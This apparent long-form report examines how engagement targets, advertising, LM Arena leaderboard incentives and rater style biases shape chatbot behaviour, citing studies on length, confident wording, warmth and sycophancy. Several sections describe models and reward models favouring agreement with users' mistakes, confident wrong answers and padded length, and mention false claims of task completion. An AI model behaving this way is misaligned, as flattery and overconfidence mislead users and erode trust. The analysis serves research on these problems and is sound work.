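OpenAI began tracking usage closely in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience-measurement firm, which it later bought, to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of ChatGPT. Turley said this was controversial because researchers had until then judged their work by whether it impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

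In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI said it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it does track repeat visits over a day, a week and a month, and treats them as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". OpenAI calls its goal "healthy engagement".

The argument works well for someone who brings ChatGPT a tax form, gets it done correctly in three minutes, and comes back next year, or next week with something else. It works less well for someone who comes back every evening because nobody else is awake. A return visit counts the same for both, so calling the use "healthy" requires some other measurement.

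In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI and told all staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo listed goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

A goal like this doesn't specify a reward, and staff could pursue it with a better app or cheaper subscriptions without changing the model. But in his message, Turley partly blamed how the model came across to users, which gives the people who design its behaviour a reason to make it more appealing and to favour candidate models that do well on daily return. Neither the message nor the memo, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report them, shows that any particular training signal changed as a result.

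The commercial pressure continued afterwards. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*, OpenAI missed an internal target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and its rate of subscriber cancellations was causing concern.

### Can ads and return visits be kept apart?

Advertising gives a company another reason to want frequent visits. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 for adults on the Free and Go plans in the United States, and later extended the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-policy clinic. OpenAI says the ads help pay for the free and cheap plans. Free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

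Before the launch OpenAI published a set of principles, which include "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and a promise that ads don't influence answers. A manager responsible for the ads business has said that user trust ranks above user value, advertiser value and revenue, in that order, according to the trade magazine Communicate. Communicate also notes the doubts of Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, who warned in The New York Times about strong commercial incentives. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) singled out the pledge on time spent as the harder one to keep. Google said around then that it had no plan to put ads in Gemini, according to Built In's *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?*

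OpenAI could keep its promises about answers and time spent to the letter and still let advertising affect which model people get. Suppose two candidate models give equally accurate answers, neither has been exposed to ads, and one brings back 1% more users each day. That model wins on a measure OpenAI openly follows, and its users also see more ads. Neither promise rules out choosing it, because the first covers only what an advertiser can do to a reply and the second doesn't cover daily return. No published evidence shows that ad revenue has decided a release at OpenAI. A rule that release decisions must ignore ad revenue would not be enough to prevent that, because daily return would carry much of the same information.

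### Are the heaviest users better off?

If frequent use were a good sign of benefit, the heaviest chatbot users should be doing at least as well as others. In a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

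Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, ranging from about one minute to 28. Those who spent more time ended the study lonelier, socialised less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and on problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. All four associations held after the researchers accounted for each person's starting scores. They were small, with coefficients between 0.03 and 0.10 on scales spanning three to five points.

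The study can't show that the extra use caused any of this, because participants chose how long to chat. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone whose relationship ends in the second week may both talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier by the fourth. Every group used a chatbot, so changes over the month could reflect the season. MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a summary written jointly with OpenAI, calls the results on daily use "correlations, while not causal". The findings had not been peer reviewed when the summary appeared, and they covered only English conversations with people in the United States.

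People randomly assigned the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, about 40% more than the 4.4 minutes spent by those assigned text. According to the joint summary, they did not end up worse off than the other groups. This is some evidence against the view that a more engaging product must harm its users, though the difference was under two minutes a day and the experiment lasted a month. Overall, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a company can't treat heavy use as proof that people are benefiting.

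MIT Media Lab reports that an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions found emotional use to be rare and concentrated in a small group, so averages across the platform may not reveal its effects. This is a serious problem for A/B tests, which compare averages. After GPT‑5 came out, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

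Suppose a candidate model doubled the share of users with heightened attachment, from 0.15% to 0.30%, and each newly attached user began returning every day instead of 40% of the time. Daily return would rise by 0.09 percentage points, which is too small to detect reliably in a test with 235,000 users per group. The company would also count the rise as a small success, although it reflects harm.

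OpenAI has enough users to detect the problem. If it counted attachment directly and ran the test long enough for attachment to form, it would need about 16,000 users per group to detect the doubling. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary users would raise the requirement only to about 86,000 per group. In May 2025, OpenAI said that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals to show how sycophantic its model had become.

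## How does competition for leaderboard rank change models?

Unlike the results of a company's A/B tests, which stay private, LM Arena's ranking is published and read by customers and journalists. Developers therefore have a reason to give their models qualities that win votes on the site, whether or not those qualities help their own users.

### From anonymous votes to a score

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. She picks the better answer or calls it a tie, and then the site reveals which models wrote them. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the visitor couldn't see the names. (The company shortened its name from LMArena to Arena in early 2026.)

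The site converts votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, but it gives each model one score for everything it writes, whereas a reward model scores individual answers. The scale works like chess ratings:

share of votes A should win against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of the votes between them, while a 10-point lead should give it only 51%. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that the site counts a tie as one win and one loss, and gives a clear result double weight.

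If model A usually beats model B and B usually beats model C, the formula puts A above C even if voters never compared the two directly. This saves a lot of voting. By the time of LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, visitors had evaluated more than 400 public models, which could form about 80,000 pairs.

### How firm is first place?

Huang and colleagues tested how much a ranking depends on individual votes. They estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ranking to confirm the change. In a set of 57,477 votes from LM Arena, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of OpenAI's GPT‑4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

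In both of those votes, the second-placed model lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Upsets matter so much because each vote moves the scores in proportion to the gap between the result and the formula's prediction. If a strong model is given a 95% chance of winning, a loss moves its score 19 times as far as a win does.

| Ranking | Votes or matches | Removals that change first place | Share of the total |
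|---|---|---|---|
| LM Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| LM Arena, images | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| LM Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| LM Arena, search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, expert judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |

These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the votes that mattered most. Losing two votes at random would rarely change the order. The two GPT‑4 versions were also nearly tied, so picking the wrong one would have mattered little. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because of its expert judges and carefully written questions, but it also ranks only six models, so near-ties are less likely.

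Scores on LM Arena are more trustworthy than ranks, but launch announcements and headlines tend to quote the rank. A developer can gain or lose first place by a margin that no user would notice. Researchers have shown that organised groups could shift the top ranks with dishonest votes. The site tries to prevent this with bot detection and voting limits.

### Who votes?

In January 2026, LMArena (2026) claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and over 60 million conversations a month. Anyone can vote, without screening or training. Voters presumably come to try out models, and most will never act on the answers they judge.

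*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the most extensive outside audit of the site, gives some idea of what they ask. It combined data on 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere, a developer whose own models compete on the site, and that they began the audit after noticing that one of those models was appearing in few comparisons. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted the paper.

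Singh and colleagues say that the voters lean towards software developers, which may explain the many puzzles and maths problems. A published sample of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. Prompts can't exceed 12,000 characters, so voters can't test models on long contracts. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%.

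Surge AI checked 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells human-labelled data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that volunteers judge badly. Two people choosing at random between two answers would disagree about half the time, so if the figure is typical, the voters and Surge AI's checkers were probably judging different things. Surge AI's explanation is that voters reward answers that look impressive over answers that are correct.

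### Testing many variants and keeping the best

A high rank brings publicity and can also settle decisions inside a company. Singh and colleagues point out that developers usually finish with several candidate models, each better at different tasks, and that a clear lead on a leaderboard can determine which one they choose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed LM Arena in a memo to staff.

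A developer can raise its model's rank by testing several versions on the leaderboard site and releasing the one that scores best, or by training on data from the site.

Before a launch, developers enter unreleased models under code names, and visitors vote on them without knowing who made them. Singh and colleagues collected random comparisons from January to March 2025 and asked the code-named models who had built them. From the answers, the researchers attributed 27 models to Meta, which tested them in March, just before it launched Llama 4, and ten to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the site's separate board for images. The counts are approximate because a chatbot can name the wrong maker, and Meta's may be unusually high because the launch was so close.

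When a developer tests several variants and releases the best one, only that version's score appears on the public ranking. Part of that score is luck, for the same reason that the winner of an A/B test looks better than it is. Singh and colleagues estimated the gain from this selection in a simulation, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

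Arena replied that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the boost shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote.

Arena's figure is plausible if the lead comes only from luck. After 3,000 votes a score has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would lead their average by about 14 points by chance. But variants trained in different ways aren't equally good at winning votes. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), the best of 27 would lead the average by about 40, and collecting more votes would not remove that lead. Arena regards a real lead as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair defence if votes reflect quality. If voters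 also reward something else, such as length, private testing helps the developer find the variant that has the most of it.

In a small experiment on the live site, Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere image model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the error margins overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but it also supports the researchers' point that a developer allowed to keep the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

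The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew they could test several variants. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer may enter as many variants as the system can handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. Even if the rules are the same for everyone, a company that produces dozens of variants gains more from private testing than a university that produces one.

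Private testing lets visitors influence a model before its release, and LMArena has defended it on those grounds. The site had run more than 300 private tests by the time it had ranked 400 public models.

### Training on data from the site

LM Arena sends each visitor's prompt to two models, whose answers the visitor compares. A company that runs its own model therefore receives every prompt the model answers. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%.

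The shares differ partly because the site shows some models more often. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. Private variants collect prompts too. The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model stops collecting prompts but keeps a score that reflects the questions people used to ask, which can distort the ranking.

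Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that open models make up 40.9% of its data, far more than the paper implied. Much of this dispute is about definitions. Singh and colleagues count models such as Meta's Llama as open-weight rather than open-source, and their two categories together make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

To measure the data's effect, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from LM Arena. GPT‑4o then compared each model with Meta's Llama‑3.1‑8B‑Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The last column shows results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

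| Training examples from LM Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

If human voters had judged the answers as GPT‑4o did, the rise in ArenaHard win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% would be worth about 200 points on LM Arena, far more than either side's estimate for private testing. Arena objects that they might not have, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with the site's human rankings. But that correlation is across different companies' models, so it doesn't show that this kind of training would raise a model's human score by as much.

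The researchers take the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model adapted to one kind of test without improving generally. MMLU is an odd choice for this check because a model can learn to explain things more clearly without learning new facts, and multiple-choice questions wouldn't measure that improvement. Ordinary requests from a company's own customers would have been a better test.

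Some of the gain from training on the site's data may come from repeated prompts. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, and 9% appeared again in identical or nearly identical wording. A developer with one month's prompts can therefore predict some of the prompts its models will be tested on the next month.

Prompts show a developer what visitors ask, but they reveal user preferences only when the developer also knows which answer won. An older version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed companies testing unreleased models to receive samples of up to 20% of the votes. A company with only the prompts can still score answers to them with its own reward model. It can also use the prompts to decide how much coding or poetry to include in training, which lets it adapt its model to the site without training on the site's conversations.

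### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LM Arena, which put it second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then corrected himself to say that the ranked model was not the Maverick that Meta had released.

LM Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It fell from second to fifth when the site applied style control, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. The site then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

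In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the site said Meta should have made clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference", and promised to update its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta replied that it experiments with different versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained on test sets.

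The drop of 30 places suggests that a developer can move a model's rank a long way by training it for votes, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because Meta didn't publish how the training of the two versions differed. The Decoder cautions that many models on the board had almost the same score, so a modest fall in points could lower a model's rank by many places. Style control lowered the experimental version by only three places, which suggests that most of its advantage came from something other than length and formatting, perhaps its tone or better answers.

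Meta entered the leaderboard with a model named Llama‑4‑Maverick‑03‑26‑Experimental. If "03‑26" is a date, it falls in the month when Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta variants, so Meta may have tuned its models for votes and then picked the best one.

### The site in late 2026

Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has since become a business that sells services to companies it ranks. It raised $100 million in May 2025, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*, and another $150 million in January 2026. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

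Most of Arena's commercial growth followed the launch of a paid evaluation service in September 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualised revenue passed $30 million that December and had reached $100 million by June 2026. The service gives AI companies detailed analysis of how their models perform with the site's users, so a paying developer can learn more about what wins votes than the public ranking shows. It also makes Arena financially dependent on companies whose models it ranks.

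Arena has tightened its rules since the Maverick episode but has not adopted all the changes that Singh and colleagues called urgent. The right-hand column comes from Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| What Singh and colleagues asked for | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every tested variant's score, with no withdrawals | Developers may withdraw unreleased models, and receive their results privately |
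| Set a strict limit on private variants per company | No fixed limit; developers may test several, within the system's capacity |
| List every model the site stops showing | A public list of all models retired from comparisons |
| Show models to voters more evenly | Public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments for ranking integrity and user experience |

When a developer releases a model that it had tested under a code name, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This should remove most of the luck from the score, but not the real advantage of having chosen among many variants. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its public release must also confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ, a rule that would have applied in a case like Maverick's.

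Developers also seem to have lost one way of tuning a public model for the site. The 30 April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let a developer choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the visitor's question. The current policy doesn't mention this option. Arena still shares conversation data with developers when it tests their unreleased models, with the stated aim of helping them improve those models.

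Constantin describes Arena as a leaderboard that every major lab uses, and LMArena said in January that OpenAI, Google and xAI all drew on its evaluations to improve their models for "user preferences". Votes therefore probably influence training at some of these companies. But LMArena benefits from saying its evaluations are used, and none of the three companies has to disclose whether the votes serve as a reward, a final check or just complaints for staff to read.

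A single overall rank is a less obvious target than it was in 2025 because Arena now has separate boards for web development, search, documents, images, video and agents. A coding model can lead one board without writing the most charming answers on another. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), the company has moved beyond preference votes to measure factual accuracy and agent performance.

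In October 2026 Arena added an alignment ranking, which assesses models for unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary version, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 placed sixth. Visitors comparing two confident replies can easily miss a false claim that a task is finished, so a developer competing on this ranking would have a reason to fix faults that ordinary voters often don't penalise.

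## What wins approval apart from the quality of the answer?

A *style bias* is a preference for length, formatting, tone or agreement regardless of the answer's quality. Measuring it requires comparing answers of equal quality, which few studies fully achieve. Some researchers rewrite one answer in several styles and show the versions to different people. Others adjust thousands of ordinary votes for quality statistically, which gives larger samples but weaker evidence about causes.

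### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three collections of paired answers. In one, human annotators compared answers to open-ended questions and preferred the longer one 55.7% of the time. In another, from the technical forum Stack Exchange, the longer answer had more upvotes in 59.6% of pairs. These comparisons did not control for quality, so longer answers may have won partly because they were better.

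Training turned this mild preference for longer answers into a strong one. On the open-ended questions, the reward model's scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Reinforcement learning against that reward model lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. The total reward rose by 0.82, but only by 0.02 among answers of the same length. On the Stack Exchange questions, about half of the gain remained after this adjustment for length, partly because the answers there were already close to the length limit.

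The reward models seem to have relied on length because it was easy to learn. They learned little from most comparisons, and the ones they predicted most confidently were mostly those in which the longer answer had won. When the researchers balanced the open-ended comparisons so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing worked much better on the Stack Exchange data, where the assistant's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and AI judges preferred them 57% of the time.

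Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On open-ended questions, the assistant trained this way beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, while an assistant trained on human preferences beat it in 58%. AI judges decided the comparisons, and they may also favor longer answers. But choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text and won only 48% of comparisons. Training on length had apparently changed something besides length, and the researchers suspect that it made the answers more descriptive.

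These experiments used older 7-billion-parameter models, but the problem remains. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the features that reward models can favour regardless of helpfulness.

### How LM Arena adjusts for style

In the summer of 2024, GPT‑4o‑mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, was level with Anthropic's larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LM Arena. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tried to find out how much of this was due to presentation. LMSYS was the research group that ran the site at the time, and its method, *style control*, adds four variables to the Bradley–Terry regression that produces the scores:

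log-odds that A beats B = (A's strength − B's strength) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × lists + γ₃ × headers + γ₄ × bold text

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. Each style variable is the difference between the two answers' values, such as their token counts, divided by the sum of those values. An extra 20 tokens therefore matters a lot if the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but very little if they have 500 and 520. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the γ values together from the same votes. If a model wins mostly when its answers are longer, the regression attributes some of its wins to length and lowers its estimated strength.

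In LMSYS's regression, length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If each variable was normalised in the usual way, so that one unit is a standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes against an equally strong model, a gain of about 43 points on the site's scale. The same increase in lists would win less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with lists also tend to be longer, so the size of each effect depends on which other variables the regression includes.

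LMSYS then compared the ranks before and after the adjustment. Models with nearly equal scores share a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o‑mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok‑2‑mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Under style control, GPT‑4o‑mini fell five places and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two, which fits the suspicion that presentation had narrowed the gap between them. But the regression can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the content that makes an answer longer. Suppose one answer gives only the boiling time for an egg, while another adds a line about eggs straight from the fridge and a line about altitude. One voter picks the longer answer because it looks thorough, and another because her eggs are in the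 fridge. Both votes count as wins for the longer answer, and style control discounts them equally, which removes a bias from the first vote but penalises the model for a more useful answer in the second.

LMSYS acknowledged that length is hard to separate from quality, and gave the example of a worked explanation of a reasoning question, which makes an answer both longer and better. Testing them separately would take an experiment in which researchers pad an answer without adding information, or shorten it without losing information, and then collect votes on both versions. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials. Arena's current copy of the post, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, still includes that plan and the warning about length.

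The style adjustment can also correct for losses that style didn't cause. The Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reports, based on the published votes, that GPT‑4o‑mini had a distinctive style of lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Refusals are usually short and plain, so the regression may attribute some of the losses they cause to style and raise Claude's adjusted rank more than it should.

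### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously when summarising news articles, describing products and explaining how to do things. Crowdworkers, all native English speakers, marked the errors in each answer, and a separate group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. Because the instructions might have changed how many errors the answers actually contained, the researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error and treated their own labels as the truth.

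The crowdworkers underestimated factual errors overall, especially in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the authors counted fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

Assertiveness also correlated with the quality score (0.68), but this alone doesn't establish a bias because good answers may simply sound surer, as Hosking and colleagues point out. The comparison with their own labels is better evidence, though they were checking their own hypothesis. They also excluded refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers to 24% under the cautious instructions. In a related analysis of ordinary answers, a refusal lowered the quality score much more than a factual error did. Training a model on such scores would therefore favor confident guesses over refusals.

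Reward models can have the same bias, and they are easier to test because a researcher can change only the wording of an answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes experiments in which reward models scored an otherwise identical answer higher when it ended by stating higher confidence. They could also score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

### Warmth

In 2025 Arena extended style control to emoji and tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. According to Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate that a 100-point rating lead would produce. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to make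 fun of them.

These win rates don't control for quality, and a cheerful model may also give better answers. When Arena adjusted for formatting, emoji and tone together, Grok‑3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Those shifts don't show the effect of emoji alone, but positive tone still had a strong effect when the team removed the formatting variables.

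Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested warmth more cleanly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They asked 804 people recruited online to imagine they had written one of four Reddit posts about a personal dispute. In all four cases, Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that told them they were right or wrong, in a neutral or a friendly style. GPT‑4o had rewritten the neutral replies to make the friendly ones, keeping the content the same.

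The friendly style had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right, but it did affect their *moral trust*, meaning how much they trusted the model's honesty and good intentions. If the regression uses the usual 0-and-1 coding, friendly replies that disagreed with the user scored 0.41 points higher on moral trust, on a scale from 0 to 7, than neutral replies that disagreed. Friendly replies that agreed scored 0.39 points higher than the same baseline, so agreeing did not add to moral trust when the reply was already friendly. The margins of error are wide, so this is only a hint for developers that a model may be able to disagree with users and keep their approval if it does so kindly.

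### Agreement

People in the same experiment still preferred to hear that they were right. On average across both styles, they rated the agreeable replies 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again.

The results were similar when 800 other people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT‑4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. Users of the agreeable model rated its quality 9% higher, trusted it 8–9% more and were again 13% more likely to want to return. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. The version published in Science, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), added a third experiment, in which telling people that a reply came from a human rather than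 an AI did not significantly change either judgement.

The live experiment compares a model that always took the user's side with one that always opposed the user. A balanced reply might have scored higher than either, so the 9% doesn't measure what a developer would lose by making an assistant more candid. Nobody established who was right in those real conflicts either, whereas the Reddit cases at least had a community verdict.

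*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, gives earlier evidence that training data rewards agreement. It analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness. GPT‑4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a regression used these labels to predict the crowdworkers' choices. With the other features held equal, a single feature could change an answer's chance of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although the data also rewarded truthfulness. The adjustment for quality depends on the accuracy of GPT‑4's labels.

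*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from Meta, distinguishes deserved from undeserved agreement. The researchers had an AI grader score how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test cases. The researchers applied it to three datasets: Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons, LM Arena votes, and Community Alignment, the five-country collection in which participants relied on their own opinions. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

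| | Anthropic crowdworkers | LM Arena visitors | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

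Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter, because much of the preference for agreement occurs where the user is right. This is a fair reading of the crowdworker data but fits the LM Arena data less well. There, the gap was largest when a moral or personal claim was invalid, and it rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes questions to 16.3 on high-stakes ones. The figures for individual types of claim are less certain than the totals, since some may be based on little more than 100 pairs.

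The differences between datasets may come partly from who was judging. LM Arena visitors are often judging answers to their own claims, while Anthropic's crowdworkers were playing the part of a user. Agreement may well please people more when the opinion is their own, which would make product users more biased towards it than hired raters.

The more agreeable answer won about 59% of the LM Arena votes, excluding ties. At that win rate, an ideal trained model in the earlier two-answer calculation, with a penalty strength of 0.1, would give the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 97% of the time. The effect is smaller in practice because real answers also differ in accuracy and much else.

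Current reward models sometimes reward agreement with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt in which a user had made a mistake or pushed back. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of these prompts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found significant sycophancy in all five reward models it tested, but much less in the four newer ones than in the older one.

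Replacing human raters with an AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model chose between answers guided by Claude's published constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model the researchers fitted to those choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

### Which of these biases harm users?

Some of what looks like bias is a reasonable preference. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a person who has just lost a job may want kindness as much as advice. Length can also carry useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* accepts that some of the link between length and reward is genuine and can't be removed.

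Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to compare persuasive replies that agreed with the user's mistake with two kinds of correct reply. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because the explanation helped the correct reply win, penalising its extra length would have favoured the mistake.

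A practical way to distinguish matters of taste from harmful preferences is to ask whether users can see the drawbacks of what they prefer. Someone who gets six paragraphs in reply to a simple question can see that the answer is too long, and someone who dislikes emoji notices them immediately. Length, formatting and emoji are therefore mostly matters of taste, and a setting that lets people choose resolves much of the disagreement. These features do harm mainly when they make a poor answer look careful.

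Confident wording and undeserved agreement are worse because their harm is harder to notice. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed errors in assertive answers even though finding errors was their job, so an ordinary user is unlikely to do better. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people called the agreeable model objective or fair about as often as the disagreeable one. Letting users choose between assistants therefore doesn't help much, because they may pick the more agreeable one believing it is more honest.

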